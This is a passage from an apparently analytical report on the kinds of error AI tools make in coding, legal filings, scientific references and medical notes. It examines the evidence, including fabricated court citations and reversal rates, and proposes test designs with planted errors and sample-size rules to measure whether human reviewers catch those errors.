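If these figures are right, AI removed many errors that are easy to find and added others that are hard to find. How much harm this does depends on the starting numbers, which Apiiro does not give. If a company began with 1,000 syntax errors, 500 logic bugs, 20 design flaws and 10 privilege-escalation paths, AI would remove about 1,060 errors and add about 63. Total harm would rise if each added error did, on average, more than 17 times as much harm as each one removed. That is quite possible, since syntax errors usually stop a program from running and so rarely reach its users.

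Apiiro also does not explain whether the percentages are totals or rates per change. It reports that developers with AI saved three to four times as many changes as those without. If the percentages are totals, design flaws per change fell, and privilege-escalation paths per change rose by 40% at most. If they are rates, the increases are as large as they look. Apiiro has a commercial interest in the more alarming interpretation, and it does not explain how it separated AI's effect from other differences between the developers. The count is a reason to look for design flaws in AI-written code, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

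### Twice the output, no more reversals

Evidence from one company's working code is more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues usually review before adding them to the shared code.

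By the end of the study, most developers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The newest model during that period was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the company's records do not show which model each developer used.

| Measure | Before the target or early in the study | April 2026 or late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
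| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Developers' output doubled, but AI may not account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier work and with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that using AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once, so it could have come from better models or from something else.

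The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Developers would presumably have had to undo more of the AI-written code if it had been much worse, so these results count against a sudden fall in quality, especially since people were reviewing less of the code.

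Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than output as a whole. The extra fixes may have cleared up old problems that nobody previously had time for, or repaired errors in the new code. The researchers could not tell which because they had no record of when each bug began.

### What reversals can miss

Developers reverse a change only if it has a fault, somebody notices, and undoing it is the easiest remedy. The share of changes they reverse is roughly:

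r = d × n × u

Here d is the share of changes with a fault, n is the chance that somebody notices the fault, and u is the chance that developers then undo the change. If 4% of changes have faults, people notice half of the faults, and developers undo half of the changes with noticed faults, r is 1%. With the same u, r is also 1% if 8% of changes have faults but people notice only a quarter of them.

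Security flaws are the clearest example of errors that people may not notice, because a program with a privilege-escalation path works normally until somebody misuses it. Code that is hard to maintain also causes no visible failure at first. Developers may also undo changes less often, since AI lets them write a repair quickly instead. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reversals and later fixes misses defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and the labelled ones may have been safer than average.

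This can explain only so much. Reversals rose by a factor of 1.4 and output by a factor of 1.8, so r fell by about 22%. For the share of faulty changes to have doubled over the same period, n × u would have had to fall by about 60%. A drop that large is hard to believe for ordinary bugs, which customers and colleagues tend to report, but easier to believe for security flaws.

Reviewers also seem to be looking less closely elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, whether or not AI had written the code. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, AI-written changes received about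 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same developer in the same month. The overall drop in review may therefore come from the growing amount of code rather than from reviewers trusting AI-written changes more.

### Court cases that do not exist

A legal citation gives details such as the parties' names, the court and the year so that anyone can look up the decision. A language model can write a perfectly formatted citation for a case that never happened, which is an extreme kind of false precision because every invented detail looks checkable. In 2023 a judge in New York penalized two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

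Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions involving material made up by AI, most of it fake citations. The list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, leaves out fake citations that no court mentioned. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

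Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. But cases can reach the list late, which makes recent quarters look better than they are. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) noted that the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October, so Charlotin added 150 over the next six weeks. At most 117 of those can belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 came from earlier quarters. The third-quarter figure will probably rise, which may reduce the 19% fall since the first quarter.

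The list also cannot show how often AI makes up a citation, because nobody knows how many court documents people write with its help. Use among lawyers is growing. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of cases fell while use rose, the error rate probably fell even faster. But most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and their use of AI is harder to measure. Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

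### What was wrong, and who noticed

Some corrected legal briefs still contained errors. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking its citations, then filed a corrected version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the new version no longer had the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, which the defendants also noticed. Lawyers for the US campaign group NCOSE filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases, according to Masnick of the technology site Techdirt.

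Sometimes a judge raises the problem. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that West Virginia's highest court questioned a lawyer in October 2026 about misquotations and "fabricated" syllabus points. Syllabus points are the court's own numbered summaries of the law, so the judges were unusually well placed to notice invented ones.

In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 court cases affected by AI problems in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make readers weep and secure the longest possible sentence. The officer's request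 was itself the error, a mistake in Reason's sense, and checking the citations would not have revealed it.

An English prosecutor's error looks more like a mode error. The prosecutor cited a case that does not exist, and The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A search engine may show links to real pages on the same screen as text that a model has just written. Someone who mistakes the model's text for a real source is misreading what the machine has done, as the Royal Majesty's officers did when they took estimated positions for satellite ones. The report does not establish that the prosecutor made this mistake, but it is a likely explanation.

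### When the case is real but the claim is not

A tool that searches a legal database before answering should invent fewer cases, because it has real ones to cite, but it can still describe a case wrongly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found errors of this general kind, called hallucinations, in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. The tools may have improved since then.

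False descriptions of real cases are harder to catch than fake cases. A clerk can discover in seconds that a case is missing from a database, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it does not support an argument. Suppose that a firm's drafts contain ten fake cases and five false descriptions of real ones, and that checks catch 90% of the fakes and 40% of the false descriptions. One fake and three false descriptions get through. A search tool that removed every fake but left the false descriptions would cut the errors in the drafts by two-thirds, but the errors in the filings only from four to three. This would still be an improvement. The number of false descriptions in the filings would rise only if lawyers, seeing that all the cases were real, checked them less carefully.

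In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found that references to nonexistent work rose sharply after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932 such references. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. The rise was steeper in fields that adopted AI quickly and in papers whose style suggested AI help, which makes AI a much more likely cause than ordinary carelessness.

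The fake references also disproportionately credited well-known and male researchers. This bias is a systematic error, whereas typing errors in a bibliography would probably not favour anyone in particular.

Errors in consulting reports are harder to count because most reports are private. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, describes numerous AI hallucinations in a report on AI from KPMG, a large accounting and consulting firm. Errors in public reports are the most likely to be caught, so this one case is weak evidence of how often paying clients receive false references.

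### Notes of a doctor's visit

Doctors have begun to use AI scribes, which record a conversation with a patient, turn the speech into text and draft a note. The doctor corrects and signs the note, which has no citations to look up. Using a scribe should prevent many of the omissions that occur when doctors type notes from memory, such as a symptom that the patient mentioned in passing, but the software may introduce new errors when it transcribes the speech or drafts the note.

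An AI scribe that mishears "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty" records the wrong dose in the usual format. It may also invent a detail because notes usually contain it. Many notes record that the patient's lungs sounded clear, so the draft might include this even if the doctor never listened. A doctor who remembers the visit well can spot either error when reading the draft. A missing symptom is harder to notice because the draft gives no sign of it.

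Doctors' own notes also contain omissions, inventions and wrong details, so counting errors in AI drafts is not enough. A fair test would check both kinds of note against a recording of the same visit, using the version the doctor signed because that version affects the patient.

Suppose that doctors writing notes by hand omit 40 important facts per 100 visits and invent two, while doctors using an AI scribe omit 20 and invent ten. The scribe reduces total errors from 42 to 30, but because it prevents 20 omissions and adds eight inventions, harm falls only if an invention is less than 2.5 times as bad as an omission. An invention can do lasting damage, because other doctors may copy it into later notes or base a treatment on it. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ratio may be very different.

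There is better evidence on AI medical advice, including the study in which CORA's wrong answers led some dermatology physicians to abandon correct ones.

### How the predictions have fared

The table sets the five predictions against the evidence from all three fields.

| Prediction | Evidence | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer malformed outputs, more well-formed wrong ones | Older models' first drafts contained more invalid code than people's published code. Claude Opus 4.8 matched people on defects but had more security flaws. Apiiro's figures fit the prediction, but the method is unclear. Real cases with false descriptions have appeared in court filings. | Partly. Scanners cannot see most well-formed errors. |
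| The same error recurs across many users of one model | Older models repeated a few flaws thousands of times, and Claude often made the same types of error on the same tasks. Fake references favoured well-known and male researchers. | Yes for the models' output. The studies did not compare individual users. |
| Confident detail goes beyond the evidence | Charlotin lists 2,334 court decisions, and Yin estimates at least 146,932 fake references in 2025. | Yes, although court cases seem to be falling as models improve. |
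| Users are wrong about what the system has seen or done | An English prosecutor apparently relied on an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. | Plausible, but there are only isolated cases. |
| People do worse than they would alone when the AI is wrong | Physicians gave fewer right answers after seeing CORA's wrong ones. Reversals did not become more common at the company that He and colleagues studied, but they cannot show how people respond to wrong advice. | Yes in a medical experiment. Unknown for software and law. |

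## How to test for the new kinds of error

Most of the evidence on AI-assisted software and legal work comes from errors in finished work, which cannot show how well people perform when the AI is wrong. To measure that, researchers have to know in advance where the AI's errors are and record more than the share of correct answers.

### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose two AI assistants each answer 1,000 questions about contracts and get 950 right. Assistant A's 50 errors are spread randomly across all kinds of clauses. Assistant B is wrong on all 50 questions about liability caps, which limit how much one side can owe the other, and right on everything else.

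| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on liability caps | About 95% | 0% |
| Contracts with at least one error (20 questions each, one about the cap) | 64% | 100% |
| Errors left after asking three times and taking the majority answer | 0.7% | 5% |

The last row assumes that A's errors vary from one attempt to the next, while B's are the same each time. The 95% also depends on the mix of questions. At a firm where 40% of the questions concern liability caps, B would be right only 60% of the time.

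B is more dangerous than A if nobody knows about its weakness. Once a lawyer knows about it, B is more useful, because the lawyer can read the liability caps and leave the rest to B, whereas any of A's answers could be wrong.

Average error rates also hide differences in how real models err. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on extracting 41 kinds of clause from 510 commercial contracts. When a model found the right clause, its version contradicted the experts' version 51% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 65% to 74% for amounts and obligations, but 29% to 35% for dates. Another AI model judged the answers and counted any missing exception as an error, so these rates do not mean that half the answers would mislead a client. Nobody checked its verdicts against those of lawyers.

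GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same overall rate, about 52%. But 21.0% of GPT-5.2's errors added a condition that was not in the contract, while 23.7% of Qwen's left one out, such as the words "within 50 miles" in an employee's non-compete clause. Most of the remaining errors concerned the scope of a clause and fitted neither pattern.

A third model, Llama 3.3, was the most accurate at deciding whether a contract contained a clause (89.0%), but it missed 52.8% of the clauses about amounts. About two-thirds of the clauses it looked for were absent, so a model that often answers "not present" will score well on that measure of accuracy.

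### What to measure

A test should record the type and severity of each error. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that studies of legal AI usually measure how often errors occur, but not how bad they are or how likely someone is to catch them. Total harm depends on all three.

Testers should grade errors by their consequences, on a scale set before they see any results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided for the creditor, usually because the debtor had not responded. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrected paperwork before judgment.

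A single mark may not reflect serious errors. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted one error in each of seven copies of a project on earthquake data, then had AI models grade them along with an unchanged copy, which scored 95%. Only invented data lowered the mark substantially, while a headline that contradicted the project's own finding did not.

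The second measurement compares how people perform when the assistant is wrong with how others perform on the same items unaided. The difference is the loss from a wrong answer in the break-even model. Overall averages don't show this loss. In a controlled test, Worledge and colleagues found that 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average legal requirement with AI, but those averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

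Testers should also score the final decision, because people may notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the large errors and 29% of the small ones, but rarely changed their own ratings.

To find out whether users share errors, testers can give many people the same items and see whether they miss the same flaws. The correlation between reviewers' errors is roughly:

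ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p))

Here pᵢ is the share of reviewers who miss flaw i, and p is the average share. The result, ρ, is close to 0 if reviewers miss flaws independently and 1 if they all miss the same ones. It can go directly into the effective-number formula. Unaided reviewers' errors are correlated too, so the increase in ρ with AI matters more than ρ itself.

Testers need to measure separately how far errors spread. Suppose a tool enters a wrong renewal date in a contract register. If the date is used in d results a day and staff have a chance q of noticing the error each day, it reaches an average of d/q results before someone finds it. With five results a day and a 10% chance, the average is 50. Testers can measure d and q by planting errors in a copy of the firm's records and tracking them.

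Testers can also measure whether users know what the system did. After a review, they can ask users which files the AI read and whether it read the scanned annex, then compare the answers with the system's log. Some trials should include a failure that the system doesn't report, such as an annex that did not load. The Royal Majesty's officers did not notice for more than a day that their GPS had lost its signal.

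Finally, testers should check whether stated confidence matches accuracy. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI tools 60 cases on Indian contract law and counted their high-confidence errors. The published rates work out to 19 such errors for Meta AI, 9 for Perplexity and 4 for ChatGPT, though the gap between 9 and 4 could easily be due to chance. Meta AI's stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, but it was right at most 68% of the time. If 9.1 means a 91% chance of being right, it was overconfident by at least 23 percentage points. A fuller test would group answers by stated confidence and check that about nine in ten of the "90%" answers are right.

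### A test for contract review

A law firm that wants to know whether AI improves its contract reviews could compare lawyers alone, AI alone, and lawyers with AI. It would need about 30 short contracts that are not public, since public ones may have been in the model's training data. Researchers would plant two flaws in each of 24 contracts and leave six untouched.

Testers can use the five kinds of flaw that Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) introduced into contracts in *Better Call CLAUSE*: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, faulty structure and inconsistency. Some of these changes made a contract contradict itself, and others made it contradict the law. Omissions deserve particular care. The paper cites a construction dispute in which one missing clause led to a liability of $14.5 million, over twenty times the contract's fee.

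The AI would review all 30 contracts alone, and researchers would save its reports. Each of 60 lawyers would then review 15 of the contracts in random order, spending about half an hour on each. They would review five alone, five with the AI's saved report, and five with a saved report that researchers had altered to contain one error. Each altered report would leave out a warning, describe a flaw wrongly, or warn of a flaw that does not exist. Because lawyers would see the same reports the AI produced alone, any difference between the AI's results and those of lawyers using its unaltered reports would come from the lawyers.

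Ten lawyers would see each contract in each condition. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a similar rotation, in which the same material appears with an error for some participants and without it for others. It also scores noticing an error separately from locating it. In the contract test, a lawyer would get full credit only if the final advice to the client identified the right clause and its consequence.

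The table shows invented results for six types of flaw. A flaw that nobody catches scores 10 points if the client should not have signed, 3 if it changes what the client pays or must do, and 1 if it only needs tidying.

| Type of flaw | Points | Missed by lawyers alone | Missed by AI alone | Missed by lawyers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or date | 3 | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| "Shall" changed to "may" | 3 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
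| One term used with two meanings | 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Exception left out | 3 | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Essential clause missing | 10 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Clause that the law does not allow | 10 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Average share missed | | 30% | 22% | 19% |
| Harm from one flaw of each type (points) | | 7.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |

In this example, lawyers with AI miss about a third fewer flaws than lawyers alone but do 8% more harm, because they rely on the AI to notice missing clauses. If a checklist of essential clauses brought the share of missing clauses they overlook back to 20%, harm would fall to 4.8 points.

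Tests should also score false alarms, because each one takes time and may cost the client a lot. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, found more than 90% of the real flaws of every type in one set of contracts (recall), but only about 49% of its alarms were right (precision).

Planted flaws alone cannot measure precision, because real contracts also contain other flaws, so an unexpected alarm may be correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which shares its title with the medical report, studied mistakes in AI research papers. Researchers planted 90 mistakes to estimate recall and had people check 316 alarms on published papers to estimate precision. The law firm could have three lawyers judge each unexpected alarm by majority vote.

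### How many trials are enough

With eight flaws of each type and ten lawyers per contract, each condition would produce 80 decisions per type. If lawyers alone find 80% of the flaws of one type, 80 decisions per condition give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Having the same chance of detecting a fall to 70% would take about 290 decisions per condition. A real test would need more than these figures, which assume independent decisions, because decisions by the same lawyer or about the same flaw are not independent.

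Rare errors need far larger samples. If errors occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record comes from setting this equal to 0.05, which gives approximately:

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A single failure raises that limit to about 1 in 630. The A320's 70 test flights without recorded mode confusion show only that the rate was below about 1 in 23 flights, at the same confidence level.

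The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are clauses from 100 contracts, 30 from each, and errors within a contract have a correlation of 0.1 because a bad scan or odd drafting affects many clauses at once. The trials then count as about 770 independent trials by the effective-number formula, and the limit rises to about 1 in 250. Asking one question 3,000 times measures only how reliably the model answers that question.

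The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 5% of the 3,000 questions concern liability caps, that is only 150 questions, so the error rate on caps could still be as high as 2%. Trials on an old version of a model are weak evidence about a new one.

### Reporting illegal posts with wrong advice

Two experiments from 2026 planted several types of AI error. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people reporting illegal posts on social media. EU law requires people who make these reports to explain why a post is illegal. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, each saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the German legal provision that each illegal post broke.

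One group worked without AI. A second had an assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a short reason. A third had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions. Each assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the assistants were wrong, 74% of participants who saw arguments for and against several provisions chose the right one, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion.

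The benefit depended on the type of error. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

| Type of AI error | Example, for a post that incites hatred | Odds of a right answer with arguments for and against, relative to a single suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | Public incitement to crime | 11 times |
| Overbroad | Defamation of religions | About 4 times |
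| Out of scope | Forgery of data | About 0.8 times |

The last two figures come from combining the published estimates. So the elevenfold gain applies only to near-misses. Across all three types, the unadjusted odds were about 3.3 times as high. Out-of-scope errors did the least damage even without the extra arguments, presumably because a suggestion of forgery looks absurd beside a hateful post, so the arguments had little to correct.

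When the AI was right, the group that saw arguments on both sides did slightly worse (82.0% against 86.7%) and typically took about half a minute longer. That difference in accuracy could be chance. If it is real, the arguments improve accuracy overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time:

4.7 / (4.7 + 28) = 0.14

The assistant in the experiment was wrong half the time. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, the single suggestion would be about three points ahead, although more of its users' errors would come from following bad advice.

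The published accuracy results compare only the two groups with AI, so they do not show whether either group did worse than people without it. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the results omit the false alarms that a full test would include.

### Flawed plans for writing tasks

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied errors that pass from one step to the next. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. They planted an error in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the draft: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a reorganization of meeting minutes, and irrelevant extra steps in a news summary.

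Before giving feedback on the draft, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than the group that considered changes or failures, but not significantly fewer than the group that did neither.

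A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, appears to reverse the result. In it, the prompt to identify assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no prompt. The analysis also shows higher accuracy on tasks with errors, where the raw figures show lower accuracy. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the adjusted result supports the prompt, but the published paper doesn't settle whether this happened.

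Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment also cannot show which type of error is hardest to catch, because each type appeared in only one task. People may have overlooked the missing step because omissions are hard to see, or because the meeting minutes bored them. Rotating the error types across tasks would separate these explanations.

### When planted errors are too common

Tests usually plant errors far more often than real ones occur. The AI was wrong on half the illegal posts, on three of the five plans, and on half the cases in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. People who meet so many errors may start looking for them, so these tests could underestimate how often a rare error would get through. They could also overestimate it, since volunteers with little at stake may check less carefully than lawyers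 whose names go on the advice.

Testers can adjust for the frequency of errors by weighting results for right and wrong advice by how often each occurs in real work. But this works only if people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors when one answer in five is wrong, so 80 errors per 1,000 answers get through. If one answer in 50 were wrong, eight would get through at the same catch rate, but 14 would get through if reviewers relaxed and caught only 30%.

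One way to check is to give different groups different error rates and see whether the catch rate falls. Another is to plant a single error after a long run of right answers, as Manzey and colleagues did after 18 correct diagnoses. This is more realistic but yields only one observation per person. A firm could also plant occasional errors in everyday work, with a colleague keeping a list and removing them before the advice reaches the client. This comes closest to real conditions, but any error the colleague forgets to remove could reach the client.

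Planted errors may also be too easy. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and their first set was so basic that the AI models found them easily. They made harder ones by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the main result was measured. A catch rate therefore depends partly on who chose the errors. It is more useful for comparing lawyers with and without AI on the same flaws than for estimating how many real flaws lawyers miss.

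### Reports from real use

Incident reports can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant in a test, along with the harm they caused. To be useful for studying error profiles, each report should record the type of error, where it began, who caught it, how many people it affected and which version of the AI was in use. UK radiotherapy departments already code several of these details.

Reports leave out errors that nobody noticed, but comparing two separate ways of finding errors gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose that a random audit of a firm's contracts finds 30 errors, clients report 20, and 6 errors appear on both lists. The audit found 6 of the 20 errors that clients reported, or 30%. If the two sources are independent, the audit also found about 30% of all errors, so the total is about 100, of which 44 are known.

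The sources are unlikely to be fully independent. Obvious errors tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. An audit will also miss most omissions unless the auditors redo part of the review instead of just reading the finished advice.

### What benchmarks and official guidance cover

Several recent benchmarks for contract work, including *LegalHalluLens* and *Better Call CLAUSE*, report errors by type. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models and separately reported how often each wrongly answered that a contract had no related clause. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) covers 22 types of clause that models draft and examines which failures are most severe.

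These benchmarks test models alone, so they cannot show which errors a lawyer would catch. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a comparison that included lawyers. In high-risk drafting tasks, specialized legal AI tools gave explicit risk warnings in 83% of their outputs and general tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. The lawyers might have raised the risks with a client separately, and the published comparison does not compare lawyers working with and without AI.

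Official guidance lags further behind. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, reviewed the state's rules and guidelines on AI in legal work. Under them, lawyers should understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review its output, and some call for error rates that do not exist. A model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026 requires users to ensure that a filing contains no fabricated cases or other material, but a lawyer could comply and still miss a case that the AI left out.

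A checklist of essential clauses or a separate search can find some of these omissions with less effort than redoing the work, so Williams goes too far in arguing that redoing it is the only way to find them. But the argument still explains why a duty to review the output is a weak defence against them.

Williams also found that the guidance tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. A small office might check 50 AI-drafted filings and find no invented cases. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.
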